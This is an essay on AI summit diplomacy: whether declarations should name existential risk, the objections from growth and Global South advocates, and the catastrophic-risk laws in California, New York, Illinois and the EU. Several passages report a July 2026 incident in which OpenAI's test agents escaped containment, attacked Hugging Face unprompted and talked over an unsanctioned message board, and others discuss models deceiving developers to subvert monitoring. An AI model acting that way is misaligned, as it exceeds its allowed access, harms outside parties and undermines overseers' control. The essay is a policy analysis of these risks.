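It is unclear how much of this the sentence caused. In Geneva, the two sides also agreed to speed up arms negotiations that were already under way and accepted the principle of halving their strategic weapons. Gorbachev had a strong reason to end the arms race because the Soviet Union could not afford it. Another account from the National Security Archive describes the summit's main significance as a "fundamental learning experience" for both sides. Gorbachev emphasized the sentence when he returned home, while Reagan stressed that he had not given up the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against missiles.

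The two countries' stockpiles peaked at some 70,000 warheads in 1986, the year after the statement, according to Klein on the History website. This does not prove that the sentence failed, since governments had ordered many of those weapons earlier and treaties take years to negotiate. But anyone judging it by the 1986 warhead count would have concluded that it had done nothing.

Later leaders found the sentence easy to repeat. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted it together, without promising cuts or opening new negotiations. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin ordered its nuclear forces onto a higher level of alert. No nuclear war has followed, but there had been none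 between 1945 and 1985 either, so little of the credit belongs to the sentence.

The precedent partly supports the third premise. A shared sentence helped when two leaders wanted an agreement and had negotiators working on one, but it did not restrain anyone on its own. AI is also a harder case, for at least two reasons. Everyone in 1985 knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, whereas experts still dispute whether AI could escape control. The superpowers also owned the weapons they were negotiating about, while private companies own most of the leading AI models.

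### Prohibition, licences and a halt

FLI wants far more than a sentence about existential risk in a declaration. On 22 October 2025 it published a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The call does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met. Under the second condition, the public could refuse even a system that scientists considered safe.

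The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* mentions possible human extinction as one concern among several, but the call itself doesn't use the word "extinction". Signatories of the 2023 extinction statement did the opposite, naming the danger without demanding a specific measure. Leaving the reason out may have helped FLI attract a wider range of people, since someone worried about jobs or national security could support the prohibition without believing that AI might kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

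In September 2026, after leaders at the United Nations had called for human control of AI, Aguirre set out what FLI thought every country should enforce:

- **Licensing:** companies would have to guarantee that a system was safe and controllable before developing it, and again before releasing it.
- **Liability:** companies would be liable for significant harm, and their executives could face criminal charges.
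- **A halt:** companies would stop developing the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with less and less human involvement.
- **Exclusion:** countries would close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

Licensing could be much stricter than it sounds. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that established tests cannot give high confidence about the worst a model might do. If a licence required a real guarantee, no frontier developer could currently obtain one, and the scheme would amount to a ban until the science improved. If regulators accepted less than a guarantee, they would have to decide how much assurance was enough.

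The halt applies to a method of building AI, while the 2025 prohibition applied to an outcome, superintelligence. A regulator might find the method easier to observe, because it can ask how much of a company's research is done by AI systems. Superintelligence is harder to police, since the danger might already exist by the time a test detected it. Market exclusion is the demand best suited to countries without leading AI developers, because these countries cannot close a foreign laboratory but can refuse to buy its products.

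American voters seem to want something between the present course and FLI's full programme. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A reader commenting on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the call for a prohibition, cited a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it had been proven safe and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. These views are consistent, because a ban on superhuman AI would still allow other AI systems to improve.

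### A first step or a substitute

FLI's conduct suggests that it regards strong wording as a first step rather than an end in itself. Aguirre called the leaders' appeals for pacing and coordination "welcome" but explained why they were not enough. A few days later, Brakel responded to the Call for Control by asking for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

Some scientists had reacted to Bletchley in the same way. In May 2024, a paper in *Science* by 25 experts, including Hinton, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, named human extinction as a possible result of unchecked AI. The experts asked governments to require rigorous risk assessments and to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems. Philip Torr, a co-author, said it was time to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments", according to the University of Oxford's *World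 leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

The scientists also compared budgets. Six months after the United States endorsed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm, its AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. Acknowledging the danger had helped create the institute but had not secured funding on the scale the scientists wanted, which shows that naming a risk can help and still leave nearly all of the work undone.

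Naming the risk becomes a substitute for action when people feel that recognising a danger is a sufficient response to it. Many voters believe in the danger without treating it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in the early summer of 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculates that a quarter of all voters held the first belief without the second. Politicians who answer to such voters can gain something from a grave statement about the risk and lose little by doing nothing afterwards. Companies are similarly tempted, since signing a warning makes them look responsible while they continue to build AI.

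There is no good evidence that governments would have passed stricter laws if their declarations had used weaker words. Britain passed no AI law in the months after Bletchley, but ministers had already said they did not want to rush, and a milder declaration would hardly have changed their minds. A declaration is most likely to replace firmer action when it uses up the political effort that action would have needed. FLI mostly calls for national laws, which a parliament can pass whatever its diplomats sign, so a declaration need not compete with them.

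In the Geneva statement, Reagan and Gorbachev named the danger and also told their negotiators to work faster on cutting weapons. A declaration on existential risk would be more than a gesture if it gave named officials a similar task, such as agreeing on what would count as a halt to recursive self-improvement and how each side could verify that the other had halted. The United States and China have had a channel for talks about AI since September 2026, but have not announced plans to use it to negotiate limits.

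## The argument for putting economic benefit and present harms first

Most opponents of naming existential risk think governments have a better use for a declaration, though few think AI is harmless. Some want it to encourage economic growth, and others want it to widen access to AI. Sceptics want governments to stick to dangers they have evidence for, and many campaigners want them to protect people whom AI systems already treat unfairly. These objections have different supporters and weaknesses, so each needs a separate answer.

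### Vance's case against "hand-wringing"

On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, the US vice president, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that conferences on new technology tend to make governments too "risk averse", which leads them to regulate. He said the rules hurt small firms most, and gave the example of the EU's privacy law, which leaves them with "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of huge fines. Some companies, he said, respond by blocking European users. He thought excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and with it an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine's.

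Vance did not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic". He conceded that not every concern about safety should "go out the window", but said that "focus matters". He was arguing about priorities and did not try to show that the dangers were unreal. Near the end of his speech, he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse but not loss of control, because a sabre can't act without someone wielding it.

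American business groups and free-market analysts welcomed Vance's speech. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits devoted to safety. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before science has proved it. The institute prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets people build new things without asking first.

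The strongest form of the growth objection is that a sentence warning about risk gives officials a mandate, which they use to propose rules that delay products. Voters rarely notice what they lose, because they don't miss a medicine that would otherwise have arrived two years earlier.

But each of those steps can fail. Britain got the word "catastrophic" into the Bletchley declaration and then passed no AI law, and the same declaration said countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach. A duty to report serious incidents also costs much less than a licence for every new model, so anyone worried about growth has more reason to fight over the choice of rule than over the declaration's wording.

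### What the AI boom has added so far

Vance cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028. Investment has since grown much faster than that estimate implied. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion. Some of that money pays for things other than AI. Still, the increase continued through Bletchley and Seoul, so the warnings there did not frighten investors away. Spending might have risen even faster without the declarations, but growth on this scale makes it hard to believe that they held it back much.

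The benefit to the wider economy is smaller than the spending suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual American economy with one that had no data centre boom. He estimated that the construction and equipment had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. With the stock market boom included, GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

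Imports explain most of the gap. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on equipment from abroad, which does not count towards American output. The model predicts that if the boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year, well short of a recession. Furman stresses that this is one model, and he left out productivity gains, which he considers "debatable and not large" so far.

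Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly find small effects on productivity and employment to date, and think the recent rise in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Consistent with this, McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Kelly (2026), in *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, reports that McKinsey was surprised by how little of individual workers' gains reaches the company as a whole.

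Vance was mainly talking about the future, so these figures do not refute him. Carollo and colleagues also think large and lasting productivity gains are likely, with most of the change still to come, so a rule that delayed those gains could be expensive.

Whether one sentence in a declaration has a measurable cost is easier to answer. Furman's figures imply an American economy of about $34 trillion a year. Suppose a warning reduced the boom's whole contribution, 0.6% of GDP, by one hundredth:

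0.006 × 0.01 × $34 trillion ≈ $2 billion a year

That is a significant amount of money, but it is 0.006% of GDP, so economists could not distinguish a cost of that size from ordinary fluctuations in the economy, even if it exists.

The possible future loss is much larger. If AI would eventually raise output by 5%, a strict licensing law that delayed the entire gain by a year would cost about $1.7 trillion. A declaration that raised the probability of such a law by one in a thousand would then have an expected cost of $1.7 billion. This calculation multiplies an enormous stake by a tiny, guessed probability, as does the expected-loss argument for naming extinction. Anyone who distrusts that method when the stake is eight billion lives should distrust it here too.

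People who raise the growth objection also tend to count the growth lost to caution but leave out the growth lost to accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced slowdowns in September 2026, though no declaration required them to. A serious failure could slow the industry more than any communiqué, either because customers lose trust or because alarmed legislators pass laws in a hurry.

### Countries with more to lose from being left out

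The government of a country without frontier developers can do very little about whether a laboratory in California loses control of a model. It has more influence over whether its schools have internet connections, its engineers have computing power and the systems it buys work in its languages. If nobody acts, the country is also almost certain to be excluded from AI's benefits. A foreign minister who could make only one request at a summit could reasonably ask for access to AI, even while believing that extinction is possible.

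The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes this case for developing countries, which the organisation represents. It calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South and warns of dependence on foreign systems, some trained on those countries' own data. Its requests include money for infrastructure through a proposed Global Fund on AI, control over national data, and the transfer of technology and the skills to use it.

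Officials had made the same points in New Delhi. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), William Kabogo, Kenya's minister for the digital economy, said true access includes affordable computing power, representative data, skills and research. He added that systems that do not work in Kiswahili and other African languages will not serve citizens fairly. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, said Latin America supplies 35% of the world's lithium and 40% of its copper, which AI infrastructure needs, but could miss out on the profits and be left out of decisions. Digital Watch also reports that Brazil warned earlier in the meeting of domination by a few large technology companies.

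S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, has called AI "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South to achieve real growth, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. If he is right, a lost decade could do permanent damage, which gives the development objection some of the same gravity as the argument it opposes. He may be exaggerating, since people have often said poor countries had one last chance to catch up.

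Poorer countries have good reason not to leave frontier risks to others. An engineered virus or a cyberattack by an escaped AI system would spread beyond the country that built the model, and states with few hospitals or security engineers would cope worst. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that whether a risk is existential for a society depends on the society's vulnerability as well as the threat itself. The essay uses this argument to draw attention to present harms in the Global South, but the same reasoning implies that poorer countries have an especially strong interest in preventing catastrophes that begin elsewhere.

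Several people from these countries have drawn that conclusion. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group on AI safety governance, co-wrote *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* as lead author. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a session in New Delhi on how developing economies could help write safety standards "rather than remain rule-takers". Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, questioned whether everyone must hurry to catch up, saying in Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down."

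A single document can also combine calls for access to AI with warnings about it. Seven months after Kabogo's speech, Kenya signed the Call for Control, which advocates both human control of AI and a fair distribution of its benefits. Even the South Centre wants developing countries to help set "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks".

The conflict comes later, over particular measures such as limits on open-source AI. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI, which local engineers can adapt to their own languages without depending on one supplier. People who fear misuse may want to restrict the most capable open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Such a limit would most hurt countries that can't afford the alternatives, so their diplomats have reason to ask what a warning will be used to justify before they agree to it.

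### Is extinction too speculative for diplomats?

Before the Bletchley summit, the editors of *Nature* complained of "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. A *Washington Post* article called the danger "purely hypothetical". *Big bang, low bar* quotes both to answer them. Its title sums up the usual answer, that the larger a possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously.

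A warning that no observation could disprove is hard to put in a declaration, because a declaration records what governments jointly accept as true, and a minister who signs it has to be able to defend it at home. Governments would also never know when to withdraw such a warning. Anne Bouverot's call to leave "science fiction" behind and Michael Kratsios's attack on "speculative risks" both appealed to the view that states should describe the world as it is.

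Mohamed El Louadi (2025), who teaches at the University of Tunis, criticises the forecasts themselves in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He examines two well-known warnings from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By his account, both hold that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He traces them to an older argument that AI will improve itself explosively, become superintelligent and then prove lethally misaligned.

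An argument like this is weaker than it looks, because all three steps must be true. If each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the outcome has a 12.5% chance. If each has a 20% chance, the outcome has a 0.8% chance. Anyone who calls the outcome almost certain therefore has to be extremely confident about every step. But a declaration would only need to state that AI *could* escape control with disastrous results, and even a 0.8% chance is enough to justify that. The argument also understates the danger if the same outcome could happen in other ways, such as people gradually handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

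The first link in the chain begins with AI that speeds up AI research, and evidence published since El Louadi wrote in November 2025 means that this step is no longer pure conjecture. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to help from AI. This is still far from an intelligence explosion, since human researchers remain involved and a doubling may not lead to further doublings.

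The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to the conditions that the *International AI Safety Report* sets for a serious loss of control. The agents had an opportunity because OpenAI's containment failed. They also showed some propensity, since they attacked an outside company without being told to. Hundreds of them worked together, which a test of a single agent could easily miss.

The incident did not show that people were unable to stop the agents, or that the agents wanted to survive or gain power. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how agents handle ordinary tasks such as booking a train. One break-in also cannot establish how often such incidents happen, let alone the probability of extinction. The scientists who met in Singapore two months earlier had concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents,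 which suggests carelessness as well as a deep technical problem.

AI systems acting outside human direction can therefore no longer fairly be called "purely hypothetical", although human extinction still can. On this evidence, the governments that included "loss of control" in the Paris text of November 2026 and left out "existential" made a defensible choice.

Governments could also have defended a stronger sentence, provided it admitted the uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A similar sentence about AI would not require anyone to endorse a forecast. Supporters of "permissionless innovation" would still object, because they reject this precautionary principle as well as the evidence.

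### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The organisations that wrote to Rishi Sunak before Bletchley feared that "remote" dangers would take attention from people fired or wrongly profiled by algorithms. Many of these critics add that the subject suits large AI companies, because warning about a future superintelligence makes their products sound powerful and shifts attention to harms for which nobody can yet sue.

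Vance shared part of this suspicion. He said in Paris that "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations," governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. He therefore wanted fewer rules, whereas the campaigners wanted stricter rules on what companies already sell. The suspicion is reasonable in both cases, but a company's motive for giving a warning does not make the warning false. FLI's demands also include criminal charges for executives and a halt to some research, which are unlikely to benefit the industry.

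In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

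The researchers, both political scientists at the University of Zurich, assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic (existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI), and the fourth read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

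If the distraction theory is right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table shows the change in their ratings of such immediate harms, compared with people who read no headlines. The figure in brackets is the P value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards because they ran many tests.

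| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases, but only one of those is statistically significant. The one decrease, in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, is what the distraction theory predicts. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that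 immediate harms were more likely.

Some readers have overstated the study's findings. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately. Years of news coverage might affect people differently, and readers outside the United States and Britain might also respond differently.

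Campaigners who warn about extinction have their own reason to be cautious about that message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect the danger with their own lives. Public concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Even if talk of extinction does not reduce people's other worries, it may be a poor way to get them to write to a politician.

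None of this settles what happens inside a negotiation. A person can worry about two things at once, but if a ministry has six officials working on AI diplomacy and assigns two of them to loss of control, it has four left for everything else. Summits also last a fixed number of days, and a host can ask other governments for only so many favours. Inkstick's *Pitting existential risks against near term AI risks is a false dichotomy* urges governments to deal with both kinds of risk instead of saying they lack the resources. That is a sensible goal for governments as a whole, but an official with one afternoon left to finish a text still has to choose which risks to work on.

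To test whether frontier risks distract governments from everyday harms, a researcher would have to count working hours, budgets or paragraphs. The declarations allow a rough test. Bletchley supports the critics, because its governments set out a programme of work on frontier risks but mostly just acknowledged everyday harms. However, if frontier risks had been crowding out everyday harms, governments should have paid more attention to those harms once they dropped frontier risks, as they did in Paris in 2025 and again in New Delhi. Discussion of present harms was still muted in Paris, and the New Delhi declaration did not mention bias, surveillance or privacy.

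Investment and adoption took up much of the agenda instead. Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026) reports that critics accused the New Delhi summit of corporate capture and of physically shutting out civil society. Large companies evidently did not need talk of extinction to do well at a summit, so campaigners against present harms may have been wrong about who was competing with them for the agenda.

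### No warning, or a different one

These objections lead to two very different declarations. Vance, Kratsios and their supporters would be content with a text that promotes AI and contains no warning, which is close to what governments signed in New Delhi. They recognise some dangers, and Vance spent part of his speech on authoritarian states that steal AI technology or use it for surveillance. But they see these as matters for American security policy and trade controls, and do not want a shared warning that could become the basis for shared rules.

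Most of the other critics want more about risk in the declarations. Liz Orembo, a Kenyan policy researcher, calls fears that frontier models might deceive people or escape control "legitimate concerns". *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes these model risks from deployment risks, which arise when an institution puts a system to use. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a country whose language its developer never tested. Orembo cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A patient who followed such a translation could die, and no test for loss of control would reveal the fault.

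Orembo also explains why the usual remedies may not work everywhere. A published safety report protects people when journalists read it, regulators act on it and courts hear complaints, so it changes very little where those institutions are weak. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, which would pool scarce experts and test imported systems in African languages. A declaration could support the institute in one sentence, alongside a sentence on frontier models.

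Some groups that care little about superintelligence make stricter demands than any summit has accepted. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, reports that two civil society coalitions have called for a "global moratorium" on the sale and use of AI that seriously threatens human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, spyware and autonomous weapons. A government that wanted no new rules would find such a moratorium at least as hard to sign as a warning about extinction.

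Negotiators can satisfy critics of this kind by adding to a text, but they can satisfy Vance only by cutting it. A host who wants a warning about loss of control therefore has potential allies among people who complained about Bletchley, if the same declaration also covers failures in deployment and assigns someone to measure them. The word "existential" would be an uncertain basis for that alliance. Orembo applies it to credit-scoring systems that shut informal workers out of finance and to welfare systems that allow no appeal, because they slowly damage people's lives. If FLI and Orembo both welcomed a sentence on "existential risks from AI", they would expect governments to respond quite differently.

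## What obliges developers to consider catastrophic risk

Developers' obligations to consider catastrophic risk come from their own promises and from laws in the European Union and a few American states. Declarations are not binding, so leaving the word "catastrophic" out of one does not free developers from these obligations.

### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

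AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from a database of AI policy documents, contains the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would commit it to four steps:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
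2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. Continue only if the remaining risk would stay below them and, "in the extreme", do not develop or deploy the model at all.

The last step is a promise to stop, which is more than governments have asked of companies in any of the summit declarations. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach to any of these steps if they published the change and their reasons, so a company could drop its promise to stop and still claim to have kept its commitments.

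The companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements their home governments have joined. This clause has had little effect so far, because the governments that planned in Seoul to propose thresholds never agreed on any.

### Published frameworks and weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine developers, seven of which signed the Seoul commitments. Five of the seven (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published frameworks and expanded them as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Z.ai had published none, more than a year after the deadline it had agreed to. The index recommends that Mistral publish a full framework.

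A published framework doesn't necessarily restrict the developer that wrote it. At xAI, FLI found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisory group.

FLI also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, which fits Russell's point that no company can stop alone. But the Seoul commitments contain no such condition. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts".

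Later voluntary commitments have not fixed the problems with the earlier promise. The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 concern usage data and languages. In Paris in November 2026, developers promised to be able to shut models down but did not agree on when they would do so.

### FLI's grades for existential safety

The index also grades each company's preparations for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company received better than a D+.

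| Company | Existential safety | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C | C |
| Meta | F | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

FLI's staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, and FLI averaged their grades. The grade for existential safety is based on four indicators: the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its own safety research, and its support for research by outsiders.

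FLI campaigns for strict regulation, and it chose the companies, the indicators and the reviewers. One indicator in the information-sharing domain records whether a company has endorsed FLI's own October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement. They are well qualified, but a panel of sceptics might have graded the same evidence differently. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed.

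The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice, so some of the F grades may reflect secrecy. Even the highest-scoring companies received low marks, partly because of the state of the science. The reviewers doubted the industry's main research methods because "detection is not prevention". If nobody yet knows how to control an AI system more capable than people, even a very diligent company would struggle to earn an A.

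The ranking is probably more informative than the letters. It suggests that companies that signed the same commitments in Seoul now behave very differently.

### California: more than 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the three state laws. Before it, frontier AI governance rested largely on voluntary commitments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimates that this covers five to eight companies.

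The statute, which is available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

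A court could apply these numbers, but not the Bletchley phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The numbers cover only the size of the harm, and how likely it must be still depends on the words "foreseeable" and "material". Two developers could disagree in good faith about the same model.

Any sudden disaster that threatened humanity would harm far more than the fifty people in the statute's definition, so large developers have to assess such disasters even though the statute does not use the word "existential". A slow disaster is harder to fit into the definition, because if people lost control gradually, there might never be a "single incident" to assess.

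A large developer has four main duties:

- **Framework:** It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.
- **Release:** When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.
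- **Internal use:** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
- **Incidents:** It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If a developer has voluntarily promised in its framework to halt at a certain threshold, the state can penalise it for carrying on. But the developer may remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute itself never requires a halt, and developers do not need permission to build or release a model, as they would under the licensing that FLI wants.

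The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face helped bring loss of control back into diplomacy, but it might not have been reportable under the law on catastrophic risk. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board during a test of hacking skills, and lawyers could argue about whether that was deception.

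### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the two laws require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York's law adds a dedicated oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

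Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill uses the same figure of 50 people, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those of California and New York.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
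| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Virtually identical |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the New York deadline, and *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) gives the Illinois one.

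The main innovation in Illinois is the audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the bill set criteria for the auditor's independence, including limits on financial ties. In California, by contrast, a framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties, but the developer decides how much they see. Whether a developer has complied with the Illinois law is a narrower question than whether its models are safe, so a company with lenient thresholds could pass the audit.

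### The EU makes loss of control a risk to assess

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk". This means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition specifies no number of deaths or sum of money, so it is closer to the declarations than California's definition is. Instead, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

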